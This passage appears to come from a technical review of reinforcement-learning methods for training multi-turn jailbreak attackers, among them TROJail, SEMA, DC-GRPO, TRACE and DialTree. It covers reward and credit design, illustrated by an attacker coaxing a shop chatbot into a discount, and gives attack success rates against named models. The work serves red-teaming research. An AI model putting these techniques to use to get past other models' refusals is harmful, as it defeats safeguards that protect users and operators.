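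The choice of judge mattered more than either process reward. On HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, success fell from 84.5% to 68.5% when Llama-Guard-3-8B supplied the training scores, and to 38.5% with the much smaller ShieldGemma-2B. Outcome training is vulnerable to judge errors because one wrong score mislabels every message in the conversation. But some of the drop occurs because the default training judge is also the classifier that counts successes in the tests.

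### Whether the extra rewards bring myopia back

The refusal term is in effect the immediate harmfulness score, which myopic training maximizes. Its special case for refusals changes little, because a judge would score most refusals near zero anyway. Xiong and colleagues had argued against using this score as an intermediate signal because it hardly changes before the last turn of a successful conversation, but the refusal term still produced the larger gain in their ablation.

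TROJail is not strictly myopic, because its process rewards are summed over later turns, so a setup turn gets credit for what follows it. The concern is that these rewards favor something other than a good ending. Suppose the shop's chatbot hedges throughout one five-turn conversation, scoring 0.3 at each turn, while another conversation scores 0 for four turns and 0.8 at the last. The refusal term adds up to 1.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so it gives more reward to the conversation with the worse ending. If these are the only two conversations in the group, and relevance is left aside, the process part adds 0.15 to the first conversation's opening message and subtracts 0.15 from the second's. The outcome part is −1 for the first and +1 for the second, so the second opening still gets a much higher total.

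The result changes if the patient attacker gets its last message wrong and scores 0. The outcome score and the process rewards then both favour the conversation full of hedging, and the attacker moves towards messages that get a little from the target immediately. Most groups are like this against a hard target, particularly early in training, when the attacker hasn't learned to exploit its own preparation. If all the outcome scores are equal, the process rewards alone determine what the attacker learns. Process rewards therefore have the most influence when the outcome scores give long-horizon training little to learn from.

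The relevance term has a milder version of the problem. It rewards the relevance of each reply, so an attacker gets a higher total reward by reaching the subject early and staying there, although the factor $t/|\tau|$ reduces this incentive. Rewarding only the change in relevance since the previous turn would remove the incentive, because the rewards would then sum to the relevance of the final reply minus that of the starting point.

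Xiong and colleagues also tested whether TROJail wins because it gets to the point sooner when turns are limited. They gave it and several rival attackers more turns than the five it had trained with. TROJail stayed ahead at every limit and levelled off after seven or eight turns. Its lead therefore wasn't just due to the rivals needing more time, but an attacker can lead at every limit and still undervalue slow preparation. TROJail also took more turns on goals that were difficult for other methods. This isn't clear evidence of patience, because any attacker that stops at its first success will take longer on harder goals.

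### Planning every message in advance

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes exploration easier by shrinking the problem. The attacker writes all its messages in advance, so *SEMA* treats the whole plan as a single action and scores it on the target's final reply, a setup that suits GRPO.

Writing all the messages in advance leaves far fewer possible strategies. With three possible messages at each of three turns, there are $3^3 = 27$ plans. An attacker that reads replies needs a rule for every sequence of replies it might see. If the target can answer in three ways each time, the attacker has one choice to make at the first turn, three at the second and nine at the third, which gives $3^{13}$ (about 1.6 million) possible strategies. Writing plans in advance also lets the program produce many of them in one batch, and a tester can run a finished plan against any number of targets.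 It doesn't reduce the number of target calls in training, because the target still has to answer every message before the judge can score the last reply.

What the attacker gives up is the chance to react. For a follow-up message $a$ and a reply $y$ that the attacker can't predict,

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_y[f(a,y)] \le \mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a f(a,y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the final score. On the left the attacker commits to one follow-up, and on the right it chooses after reading the reply. Suppose the shop's chatbot answers the preparatory question by describing its policy 60% of the time, and otherwise asks which competitor has the cheaper kettle. Asking it to apply the policy scores 0.7 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, for an average of 0.46. Naming the competitor scores 0.2 and 0.7, for an average of 0.40. An attacker that reads the reply can score 0.7 every time.

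The inequality compares the best possible attackers, though, and trained attackers can fall well short of them. Feng and colleagues argue that reading the target's replies can make an attacker less effective. If the target deflects politely early on, an attacker that builds on its answers may follow it into harmless topics, a problem they call intent drift.

They designed the reward to prevent drift as well. It scores the final reply with much the same formula that Bullwinkel and colleagues apply to every turn, including a factor for whether the reply matches the goal, so a reply that doesn't match earns nothing. Without this factor, average success on AdvBench fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, while the target refused less often. Even though its horizon is the whole conversation, an outcome reward can train the wrong behaviour. When the reward was only for avoiding refusals, the attacker learned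 to ask innocent questions, which the target never refused and which never counted as a success.

A Llama-3.2-3B attacker refused to write any plans, so it earned no reward and learned nothing until the team fine-tuned it on plans of its own that contained no refusals. Allowing longer plans helped up to seven turns but hurt at ten, possibly because such a small model can't write ten good messages in advance.

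With Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, SEMA reached an average ASR@1 of 80.1% on AdvBench across three targets. The strongest rival, a single-message method, reached 46.2%. Feng and colleagues also trained the same kind of attacker in two simpler ways, each with three rounds of collecting plans and learning from them. Imitating the successful plans gave 31.0%, and DPO on pairs of successful and failed plans gave 23.3%. All three versions judged a plan by its final reply, so the gap of about 50 points between SEMA and imitation did not come from a difference in horizon. That gap is more than three times the 14-point gap between TROJail's outcome-only attacker and MTSA.

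The results are weaker evidence on whether planning ahead beats reacting. Most of the rival attackers that read replies held their conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, and Feng and colleagues then replayed the resulting messages to each target. Against any other model, those messages were responses to GPT-4.1-mini's replies rather than the target's. One of these attackers, Crescendo, still matched SEMA on HarmBench goals against the hardest target, gpt-oss-20b, at 15.1% under the strictest judge. It came close under another judge, with 35.2% to SEMA's 39.0%. Feng and colleagues name attackers that read replies and need few turns as a direction for future work.

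### Learning what an utterance is worth

A third response to scarce reward is to learn a value for each step, so that the attacker doesn't have to wait for the end of the conversation to find out how it is doing. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, first posted this approach in August 2025, under the name of hierarchical reinforcement learning. They divide the attacker into two levels. The upper level reads the conversation and writes a short instruction for the next turn, and the lower level turns the instruction into a message. A separate network, the critic, estimates what an instruction is worth:

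$$Q(s_t, g_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(v_t) - R(a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the conversation so far, $g_t$ is the instruction, $a_t$ is the message and $v_t$ is the reply. $R$ is the probability that a text is unsafe, as estimated by the safety classifier LlamaGuard, and $V$ is the expected return from the next state. The attacker therefore receives a reward at every turn, so the training is long-horizon but doesn't reward only the final outcome. The lower level also receives separate credit for individual words.

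Training used $\gamma = 0.99$, so later turns count almost in full, and the preparatory question in the shop example is worth more than the direct request. After training on a few successful follow-ups, the critic assigns a high value to any state in which the chatbot has just described its policy. The preparatory question then earns credit for reaching such a state, even if that attempt fails later. GRPO doesn't carry value estimates from one group to the next. But the critic has to learn from the same rare successes, and until it has trained on enough of them, its estimates can push the attacker's training in the wrong direction.

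The term $-R(a_t)$ also favours setup turns, independently of the horizon. A blunt message that LlamaGuard rates at 0.6 and the target refuses gets a reward of about −0.6, while an innocuous question with an innocuous answer gets about 0. Training would therefore favour the question even with $\gamma = 0$.

Belaire and colleagues report success within five turns as ASR@5, which elsewhere usually means five separate conversations. They tested each attacker on targets that saw the whole conversation and on targets that saw only the latest message:

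| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B, latest message | Llama-3.1-8B, whole conversation | GPT-5.4-mini, latest message | GPT-5.4-mini, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 75.2 | 62.5 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| X-Teaming | 50.5 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| MTSA | 33.3 | 28.4 | 31.5 | 8.0 |
| HARM | 10.2 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 20.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B resisted the hierarchical attacker better when it saw the whole conversation, presumably because the earlier messages revealed the attacker's goal. GPT-5.4-mini became somewhat easier to attack when it saw the whole conversation, as one would expect if the attacker's preparation was effective. LlamaGuard judges whether a reply is unsafe but not whether it serves the test goal, so some of these successes may come from conversations that drifted from that goal, which SEMA's reward penalizes.

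To see what the hierarchy contributes, the team trained reduced versions of the attacker. The full attacker succeeded on 75.2% of goals, compared with 47.0% when only the lower level was trained, 40.7% when only the upper level was trained, and 31.2% with no upper level. The 75.2% matches the result for a target that sees only the latest message, so the test apparently used that setting. Such a target can't be influenced gradually over several turns, but the hierarchy may have helped the attacker try varied approaches or learn from earlier replies.

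A second comparison gave the target the full conversation and allowed 30 turns, so preparation could have played a part. On HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, the full attacker succeeded on 95.0% and the version without an upper level on 35.0%. But in the full design only the upper level knows the test goal, so removing it takes away more than foresight. Belaire and colleagues did not train a version that kept both levels and set $\gamma$ to 0, which would have isolated the value of looking ahead.

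## Dividing credit among the turns

Outcome training gives every message in a conversation the same advantage, so credit often goes to the wrong turns. Suppose the attacker asks the shop's chatbot about its price-matching policy, then about opening hours, and then gets a discount by asking it to apply the policy. In another conversation, the attacker opens with the same policy question but fails because of a rude demand at the end. Training reinforces the question about opening hours as much as the request that won the discount, and it penalizes the policy question in the failed conversation as much as the rude demand.

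The more turns a conversation has, the more conversations it takes for these errors to average out. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, estimates that with 100 turns and one pass-or-fail score, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. A five-turn conversation is much closer to the single-turn case. Copying one score to every turn can be good enough in practice. A Minecraft agent trained this way in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) beat agents limited to one kind of action on a set of more than 800 tasks.

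Leaving aside the cap on each update, GRPO changes the attacker's weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of message $a$ in state $s$. Because $\hat{A}_i$ is the same for every $t$, each conversation can only push the weights towards everything it contained or away from all of it. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured these pushes while training a small model on school mathematics. With groups of two, four or eight attempts, the pushes lay mostly along about two directions. Larger groups still sped up learning, apparently by estimating those directions better. Each task had a single answer, so the result is only suggestive for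 conversations, but it gives some reason to divide credit within each conversation instead of just sampling more of them.

### Splitting the return into now and later

The judge can score every reply instead of only the last. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) describes the standard way of using such scores in GRPO, which is to treat their discounted sum as the score of the whole conversation, so every turn still gets the same advantage. Park and colleagues instead use the scores to calculate a separate advantage for each turn, a method they call DC-GRPO, for "decomposed credit".

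The return formula from earlier applies to each conversation $i$ and also to the averages over the group:

$$R_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma R_{i,t+1}, \qquad \mu^R_t = \mu^r_t + \gamma \mu^R_{t+1}$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$R_{i,t} - \mu^R_t = (r_{i,t} - \mu^r_t) + \gamma\,(R_{i,t+1} - \mu^R_{t+1})$$

The first part is how much better this reply scored than the replies at the same turn of the other conversations. The second is how much better the rest of the conversation went. Park and colleagues divide each part by its own standard deviation in the group and add the results:

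$$I_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu^r_t}{\sigma^r_t}, \qquad F_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t+1} - \mu^R_{t+1}}{\sigma^R_{t+1}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = I_{i,t} + \alpha F_{i,t}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the future part counts. The last turn has no future part, so for one-turn conversations the formula reduces to ordinary GRPO. The formula compares each turn only with the same turn of other conversations, which avoids the bias against opening messages that pooling all turns can cause.

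A second version, called dynamic weighting, has no $\alpha$. It standardizes the whole return from turn $t$, which amounts to letting the group's scores set the weights:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - \mu^R_t}{\sigma^R_t} = \frac{\sigma^r_t}{\sigma^R_t}\, I_{i,t} + \gamma\,\frac{\sigma^R_{t+1}}{\sigma^R_t}\, F_{i,t}$$

Park and colleagues treat the two versions as nearly equivalent, and their average results are close, but the versions can give a setup turn different advantages. In the earlier shop example, the direct request scores 0.3 and then 0.2, while the preparatory question scores 0 and then 0.7. If a group contains only these two conversations, the preparatory question has $I = -1$ and $F = +1$. With $\alpha = 1$, its advantage is 0, so the attacker gets no signal about which opening is better. Dynamic weighting with $\gamma = 1$ gives the immediate part a weight of 1.5 and the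 future part a weight of 2.5, so the advantage is +1.

The preparatory question loses 0.3 points now and gains 0.5 later. Dynamic weighting keeps that proportion, whereas the fixed-weight version rescales both differences to one standard deviation, so the gain no longer outweighs the loss. A group of two exaggerates this effect because every standardized value is then −1 or +1, but the two methods differ for groups of any size. The difference matters most early in a conversation. If the scores at different turns were unrelated and equally variable, dynamic weighting with $\gamma = 1$ would give the future twice the weight of the immediate score at the first of five turns and equal weight at the fourth. The fixed-weight version with $\alpha = 1$ gives the two equal weight throughout.

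Park and colleagues also show that the fixed-weight version responds more strongly to the first reply's score, as long as higher-scoring openings don't lead to much lower scores later. The shop example violates that condition, and a target that is easier to attack after preparation may violate it too.

### Credit for points already scored

Suppose the attacker holds two more conversations with the shop's chatbot. In conversation A the chatbot first gives almost nothing away (0.1), and a good follow-up then gets most of a discount (0.6). In conversation B it nearly agrees at once (0.8), but a clumsy follow-up makes it back down (0.2). With $\gamma = 1$:

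| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| First turn's score | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second turn's score | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Second turn's advantage, whole-conversation credit | −1 | +1 |
| Second turn's advantage, credit from that turn onward | +1 | −1 |

When credit is based on the whole conversation, B's clumsy follow-up gets more than A's because B's total is higher. A's follow-up gets more, 0.6 to B's 0.2, if only the second turn onward counts. Both versions of DC-GRPO use this second method, and they give the same result here because the second turn is the last.

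Park and colleagues split the whole-conversation advantage into a part from earlier turns and a part from the current turn onward. For A's follow-up, the earlier part is $(0.1 - 0.45)/0.15 \approx -2.33$ and the later part is $(0.6 - 0.4)/0.15 \approx +1.33$, which add up to −1. The ranking reverses whenever the gap in earlier scores (0.7 here) is larger than the gap in scores from the current turn onward (0.4).

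*MTDrive* (2026) describes the same problem in training a model to plan a car's route over several turns. A poor first plan gains credit from a good second one and dilutes the second plan's credit. *MTDrive* therefore scores each turn separately and standardizes the score against the same turn of the other attempts, which is the formula above with $\alpha = 0$. This stops credit from passing between turns but makes the training myopic.

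### Noise rather than bias

The two conversations make whole-conversation credit look systematically wrong, but on average it isn't. When the attacker writes its second message, the first turn's score, $c$, is already fixed. Averaged over every message the attacker might write in state $s$, the effect of $c$ on the update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, c\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

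because the probabilities of all possible messages always add up to 1. A high score on the first turn reinforces whatever the attacker happens to write next, whether good or bad, and these effects cancel. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from an introductory course on reinforcement learning, and *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) both prove this. In GRPO the cancellation is only approximate, because the program divides by a standard deviation that itself depends on how the current message turned out, but this effect shrinks as groups get larger.

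Earlier scores mainly add noise. Suppose first-turn scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to what follows, and the score after a given second message has a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the total is then $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$, compared with 0.04 for the second score alone, so an attacker trained on totals needs about seven times as many conversations to compare two follow-ups equally well. For this reason, Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* recommend counting only rewards from the current step onward.

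Leaving out earlier scores usually reduces noise, but it may not when high-scoring openings make later success less likely. The early and late scores then partly offset each other, so the total can vary less than the later scores do. In the shop example, the totals are 0.5 and 0.7, while the second-turn scores are 0.2 and 0.7.

Mishra and colleagues seem to contradict all this when they write that GRPO has a bias in multi-turn tasks that grows with each turn, because it counts past rewards and compares every turn with the value of the starting state. GRPO's estimate of a single turn's advantage is wrong for these reasons. But the error they derive depends only on the state, not on the message the attacker chooses there, and they prove earlier in the same work that such a term adds nothing to the expected update.

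If the judge scores only the last reply, there are no earlier scores to leave out. The return from turn $t$ is then $\gamma^{T-t} r_{i,T}$, the discount cancels when the program standardizes it, and dynamic weighting gives every turn

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,T} - \mu^r_T}{\sigma^r_T}$$

This again gives all turns the same single score, as does the fixed-weight version with $\alpha = 1$. DC-GRPO can therefore divide credit only as finely as the judge's intermediate scores allow. If those scores stay near zero until they jump at the end, as Xiong and colleagues observed in successful conversations, earlier turns get almost identical credit.

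### Removing a turn and rerunning the last reply

He and colleagues start from a single outcome score and work out afterwards which turns it depended on. Their method, TRACE, calculates the advantage of each turn as

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = m_{i,t}\,\hat{A}^{\,o}_i + \hat{A}^{\,p}_{i,t}, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{i,t} = 1$$

where $\hat{A}^{\,o}_i$ is the usual outcome advantage, $m_{i,t}$ is a multiplier that distributes it over the turns, and $\hat{A}^{\,p}_{i,t}$ is a deduction for refusals. The multipliers average 1, so they move credit around without changing the total.

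For a successful conversation, the program runs the turn-removal test described earlier, with a note in place of the missing turn. The credit for that turn is the drop in the final score, from the original reply, $y_T$, to the new one, $y'_T$:

$$c_{i,t} = r(x_0, y_T) - r(x_0, y'_T)$$

After repeating this for every earlier turn, the program standardizes the credits within the conversation to get $z_{i,t}$ and converts them into multipliers:

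$$m_{i,t} = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_{i,t}}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_{i,s}}}$$

The last turn always gets a multiplier of 1. At $\lambda = 0$ all turns share equally, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the credit more uneven. Take a four-turn conversation with the shop's chatbot that ends at 0.8 and has an outcome advantage of 1.73. With $\lambda = 0.5$, chosen only for illustration, the earlier turns get:

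| Attacker's message | Final score without the turn | Credit | Multiplier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the price-matching policy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.59 | 2.75 |
| Asks about opening hours | 0.8 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| Mentions a competitor's price | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 1.42 |

The policy question now gets more credit than the opening-hours question, but the opening-hours question still has a positive advantage. Every multiplier is at least $1 - \lambda$, so TRACE can reduce the reward for a useless turn in a successful conversation but can't cancel it. The same is true for a turn whose removal would have raised the final score. Because the program standardizes the credits within each conversation, credits of 0.006, 0 and 0.003 would produce the same multipliers as the credits in the table.

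Removing a turn tests whether the last reply depended on that turn being in the conversation, which can differ from how much the turn contributed. If the chatbot's second reply repeats the pricing policy, the policy stays in the history after the program removes the first turn, so the question that brought it up gets little or no credit. The remaining messages may also refer to the removed text, and the target may react to the broken reference rather than to the loss of preparation.

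Turns can also be redundant. Suppose the attacker asks about the policy twice, and either question alone is enough to raise the final score by 0.6. Removing just one doesn't change the score, so both get zero credit. Shapley values, a method from game theory that Zhang's survey covers, would give each question 0.3 by averaging its contribution over every combination of the other turns. With four earlier turns, this means scoring 16 combinations, compared with four reruns for TRACE, and most of the resulting conversations would be even less natural.

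Another problem is that TRACE compares a message with its absence, whereas an advantage measures how much better the message is than what the attacker would typically write in its place. A message can be necessary for success and still be worse than the average alternative. According to Zhang, a comparison estimates a causal effect if the tester restores the state just before the action, tries both the action and an alternative, and continues from each under the same rules. TRACE instead edits a finished conversation and regenerates only its last reply.

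He and colleagues call their estimate an approximate proxy and defend it by its results, since adding it to GRPO raised average attack success by about five percentage points. They also have the target always choose its most likely next word, which removes most of the chance variation between reruns. The estimate requires few extra target calls because the program skips failed conversations and those of one or two turns. Training against gpt-oss-20b took an average of 3.16 target calls per conversation with TRACE and 3.08 with plain GRPO.

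### Blame in failed conversations

Removing a turn reveals little about a failure, because the conversation nearly always still fails without it. For failed conversations, TRACE instead penalizes turns that look unlike the same stage of earlier successes. A classifier puts each attacker message into one of three categories by how openly harmful it is. If $q_{t,\ell}$ is the share of category $\ell$ at turn $t$ among successful conversations, the penalty for a message in category $\ell_{i,t}$ is

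$$B^H_{i,t} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{\ell} q_{t,\ell}^2 - q_{t,\ell_{i,t}}\Big)$$

In the shop example, the categories could be indirect questions, hints and direct requests. If they make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the opening messages in successful conversations, the sum of squares is 0.54. An indirect question gets no penalty, a hint gets 0.34 and a direct request gets 0.44. A simpler penalty of $1 - q$ would penalize even the indirect question by 0.3, although it is the most common opening in successful conversations.

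A second penalty applies when a message strays too far from the test goal:

$$B^R_{i,t} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{L_t - E_{i,t}}{L_t}\Big)$$

$E_{i,t}$ is the similarity in meaning between the message and the goal, and $L_t$ is a minimum taken from successful conversations. He and colleagues use only a minimum because this similarity didn't rise much during successful attacks. They present this as a challenge to TROJail, which gives relevance more weight at later turns. But TROJail measures the relevance of the target's replies, not of the attacker's messages, so both observations can be true.

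The program adds the two penalties to get $B_{i,t}$ and sets the multiplier to

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\lambda') + \lambda'\,\frac{B_{i,t}}{\bar{B}_i}$$

where $\bar{B}_i$ is the average penalty in the conversation and $\lambda'$ works like $\lambda$. The most unusual turns then take most of the blame. This assumes that the unusual turn caused the failure. An attacker that tries a new approach and spoils it with a conventional last message will learn to avoid the new approach, so the rule could narrow the range of strategies it explores. The comparison data also have to come from somewhere. He and colleagues first trained an attacker with plain GRPO against each target to collect successful conversations, a cost that doesn't show up in their figures for time per training step.

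The formula can reward the wrong turns when every conversation in a group fails but the judge gives graded scores. The highest-scoring failure has a positive outcome advantage, and multiplying that by a larger $m_{i,t}$ gives the most reward to the turns with the largest penalties. The rule works as intended only when the failed conversation scores below its group's average.

The last part of TRACE, $\hat{A}^{\,p}_{i,t}$, is a deduction for any turn that the target refuses, and it is larger early in the conversation. It applies only to the refused turn, not to the messages that led to it, so it adds a myopic element to a method that otherwise depends on the outcome. Although it penalizes refusals, in training it made the attacker's messages more openly harmful in the middle turns. The attacker did better against the model it had trained against but worse against others. For an attacker trained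 against Gemma 3 27B, success against Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 31%. He and colleagues think that the deduction teaches the attacker exactly where one target's limits are. They leave it out when they train against several targets or want the attacker to work on new ones.

### Learned values and repeated states

A failed conversation can contain a good setup turn, but neither TRACE nor DC-GRPO reliably gives that turn positive credit. TRACE's multipliers can't make a negative outcome advantage positive. DC-GRPO with dynamic weighting gives the turn a positive advantage only if the scores from that turn on beat the group's average.

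A learned value model, like the critic in the hierarchical attacker of Belaire and colleagues, can do this even if the judge scores only the last reply. With $\gamma = 1$, the advantage of a turn is

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the model's estimate of the return from state $s$. Suppose the value is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.6 once the shop's chatbot has described its pricing policy. The attacker then makes a rude demand and ends with 0. The policy question gets +0.3 and the demand gets −0.6. The two add up to −0.3, the difference between the final score and the value at the start, but the credit and the blame go to the right turns.

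How much the accuracy of $V$ matters depends on how the program uses it. If the program only subtracts $V(s_t)$ from the return that actually followed, errors in $V$ add noise but no bias, for the same reason that earlier scores add no bias. If it also uses $V(s_{t+1})$ in place of what happened later, as in the formula above, a wrong estimate can systematically favor the wrong messages. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one small value model with two outputs, one for whole turns and one for individual words. They report better results for agents trained this way, but their experiments don't involve red teaming.

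A good value model could also correct a weakness in DC-GRPO, which compares messages that follow different histories after the first turn. If an average follow-up would have scored 0.7 in conversation A and 0.1 in conversation B, where the chatbot had become suspicious, then A's score of 0.6 was slightly worse than average for its situation and B's score of 0.2 was slightly better. Their true advantages are −0.1 and +0.1, but DC-GRPO gives them +1 and −1. The problem doesn't arise at the first turn, because every conversation in the group starts from the same goal with no history.

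Another solution is to compare only messages sent from the same state. *TreeHCA* (2026) describes an earlier method, GiGPO, as grouping comparable states from different attempts and ranking the actions taken there. This suits an agent that keeps returning to the same web page. But Park and colleagues point out that open conversations rarely repeat, and that a message alone in its group has zero advantage because its score equals the group average. *TreeHCA* raises a related concern that the sampled attempts may contain few alternatives at the points that matter most.

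*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) avoids groups of one by comparing each turn with all the others and giving more weight to states with similar meanings. This assumes that similar states offer similar chances of success. "We match any competitor's price" and "We match any competitor's price, except online" mean nearly the same thing, but if the cheaper kettle is on a website, only the first leads to a discount. Park and colleagues add that the method gives unstable training signals early on, when success rates are low.

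## Searching several continuations before choosing

Open conversations lack repeated states, but a program can create them by saving a conversation and continuing it in several ways. The branches share a history, so any difference in how they end comes from what the attacker wrote after the split, or from chance. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a review of such methods, distinguishes search at test time, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, from search that improves the model itself.

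Search at test time is a form of planning, and it works even with an untrained attacker. At each turn the attacker writes several candidate messages, the program plays the conversation on from each of them, and it sends the message whose trial continuations ended best:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r\big(\tau_j(s_t, a)\big)$$

Here $\tau_j(s_t,a)$ is the $j$-th of $m$ trial conversations that continue from state $s_t$ with message $a$, and $r$ scores the ending. In the two-turn shop example, a planner that tries one good follow-up to each opening gets final scores of 0.2 and 0.7, so it picks the preparatory question. An attacker with a learned long-horizon policy sends that question without searching first, because training has made it more probable.

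The planner has to repeat its trials for every goal, and those trials show how this particular target reacts. The policy needs no trials during the test, but it depends on the new target behaving much like the one it was trained on.

### Growing a tree of conversations

DialTree uses search to train the attacker's policy. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (not the MTSA team) described it in October 2025 in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. The attacker first learns to imitate 397 conversations in which an attacker writes private reasoning before each message. In the reinforcement learning stage, it is given a goal and writes four different opening messages. The target answers each one, and each reply begins a branch that splits into four again at the next turn. A branch ends when a safety classifier labels the reply harmful, or after five turns.

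Four branches over five turns give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ endings, so the program removes branches as it goes. It drops malformed outputs, which lack either the reasoning or the message, and it drops messages that a second classifier considers off-topic. If more than 32 branches remain at a turn, it keeps 32 of them at random. When no branch ends early or fails a filter, the tree grows like this:

| Turn | Branches without a cap | Candidates with the cap | Kept |
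|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 256 | 128 | 32 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 128 | 32 |

Each surviving path from the goal to an ending counts as one trajectory. It scores 1 if any reply in it was harmful and 0 otherwise, and GRPO gives every message in the path the same advantage. This is ordinary outcome training, except that paths share their early messages, so every path through a shared message raises or lowers that message's probability.

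Suppose the program grows a two-way tree with the shop's chatbot over two turns, and only one of the four paths gets a discount:

| Opening | Follow-up | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory question | Asks to apply the policy | 1 | +1.73 |
| Preparatory question | Asks about opening hours | 0 | −0.58 |
| Direct request | Repeats the request | 0 | −0.58 |
| Direct request | Makes a rude demand | 0 | −0.58 |

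The pushes on the preparatory question add up to about +1.15, and those on the direct request to about −1.15. The question about opening hours gets only the −0.58 from its own path. The good opening therefore keeps its credit even though one of its continuations failed, and this requires no value model or scoring of intermediate turns. Separate conversations would produce the same result only on average, over many attempts with similar openings.

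### What the tree contributed

The trained attacker averaged an ASR of 81.5% across 12 targets, tested on 200 HarmBench goals with one conversation of up to five turns per goal. It was trained only against the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used no tree search at test time. Its ASR ranged from 53.5% against gpt-oss-20b to 90% against GPT-4.1-mini. The next-best method, X-Teaming, averaged 37.3%, using several untrained models that plan and revise an attack together.

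Most of that lead comes from reinforcement learning itself rather than the tree. The team also trained a smaller version on 200 goals with two branches per turn, and compared it with an attacker trained with GRPO on separate conversations. Over ten targets, the attacker trained only by imitation averaged 43.9%, GRPO without a tree 68.8%, and GRPO with the tree 77.3%. Reinforcement learning on separate conversations accounts for about 25 of the 33 points gained, and the tree for the other 8.5. The tree may also have needed fewer target calls, since 32 endings of a full two-way tree take 62 calls and 32 separate five-turn conversations take 160.

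Pruning mattered more than branching. These are averages over Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Training | ASR |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.2 |
| Tree, both filters | 76.2 |
| Tree, no topic filter | 69.3 |
| Tree, no format filter | 65.5 |
| Tree, neither filter | 51.2 |
| Separate conversations, both filters | 66.3 |

Without either filter, tree search produced an attacker no better than the one trained only to imitate conversations. Branching produces more of everything the attacker writes, including unusable output.

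The smaller gaps in these comparisons are uncertain. When the team repeated its training with five different random seeds, success against five commercial targets varied with a standard deviation of 3 to 11 points. The ablations give only one figure per version. In the smaller setup, training on 500 goals instead of 200 lowered success against GPT-4o from 77.5% to 51%, a change three times as large as the tree's average benefit. The 25-point loss from removing both filters is harder to attribute to chance.

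Success rose on all three targets as the tree's depth limit went from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. The team suspects the drop occurs because a single reward at the end is too sparse for long conversations. The cap may also explain the drop, since a two-way tree has exactly 32 endings after five turns and a cap of 32 therefore removes nothing until the sixth. The rise up to five turns may just reflect the extra chances in a longer conversation.

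Extra turns mattered much less in *David vs. Goliath* (2026), where one AI agent attacks another. On the hardest tasks, success during training peaked at 73.1% for an attacker limited to one message and 77.4% for one allowed three turns. The single-message attacker could write at greater length, but it settled on short messages.

Wider trees also helped DialTree, which improved from one branch to two and again from two to four. Its training conversations became more varied over the same range. Their Self-BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps, fell from 0.554 with one branch to 0.160 with four, but rose to 0.269 with eight as the attacker began to produce near-duplicates.

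### How training destroyed the output format

DialTree's attacker has to mark where its reasoning ends and its message begins, so that the program sends only the message. After the imitation stage it almost always did this correctly, but within 40 steps of reinforcement learning, nearly every conversation contained a malformed turn and the reward had fallen almost to zero.

The team's explanation is that about 60% of the trajectories early in training had negative advantages. The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) in such a trajectory less probable, including format markers that were perfectly correct. The remedy, adaptive masking, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

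$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the token is a format marker and } \hat{A} < 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Good conversations can then raise the probability of markers, but bad ones never directly lower it. With this rule, the reward rose steadily and the share of malformed conversations stayed below 50% for most of training, though that is still a lot of wasted output.

The explanation is probably incomplete. The team also tried leaving the markers out of every update, which removes the same penalties, and the malformed share still approached 100% after 60 steps. Training on the other words apparently damages the format too, since it changes the same weights. The filter makes this harder to correct because it discards malformed branches before GRPO scores them, so the attacker never gets a low score for producing one. Adaptive masking still reinforces correct markers in successful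 conversations, while masking them in every update removes that reinforcement.

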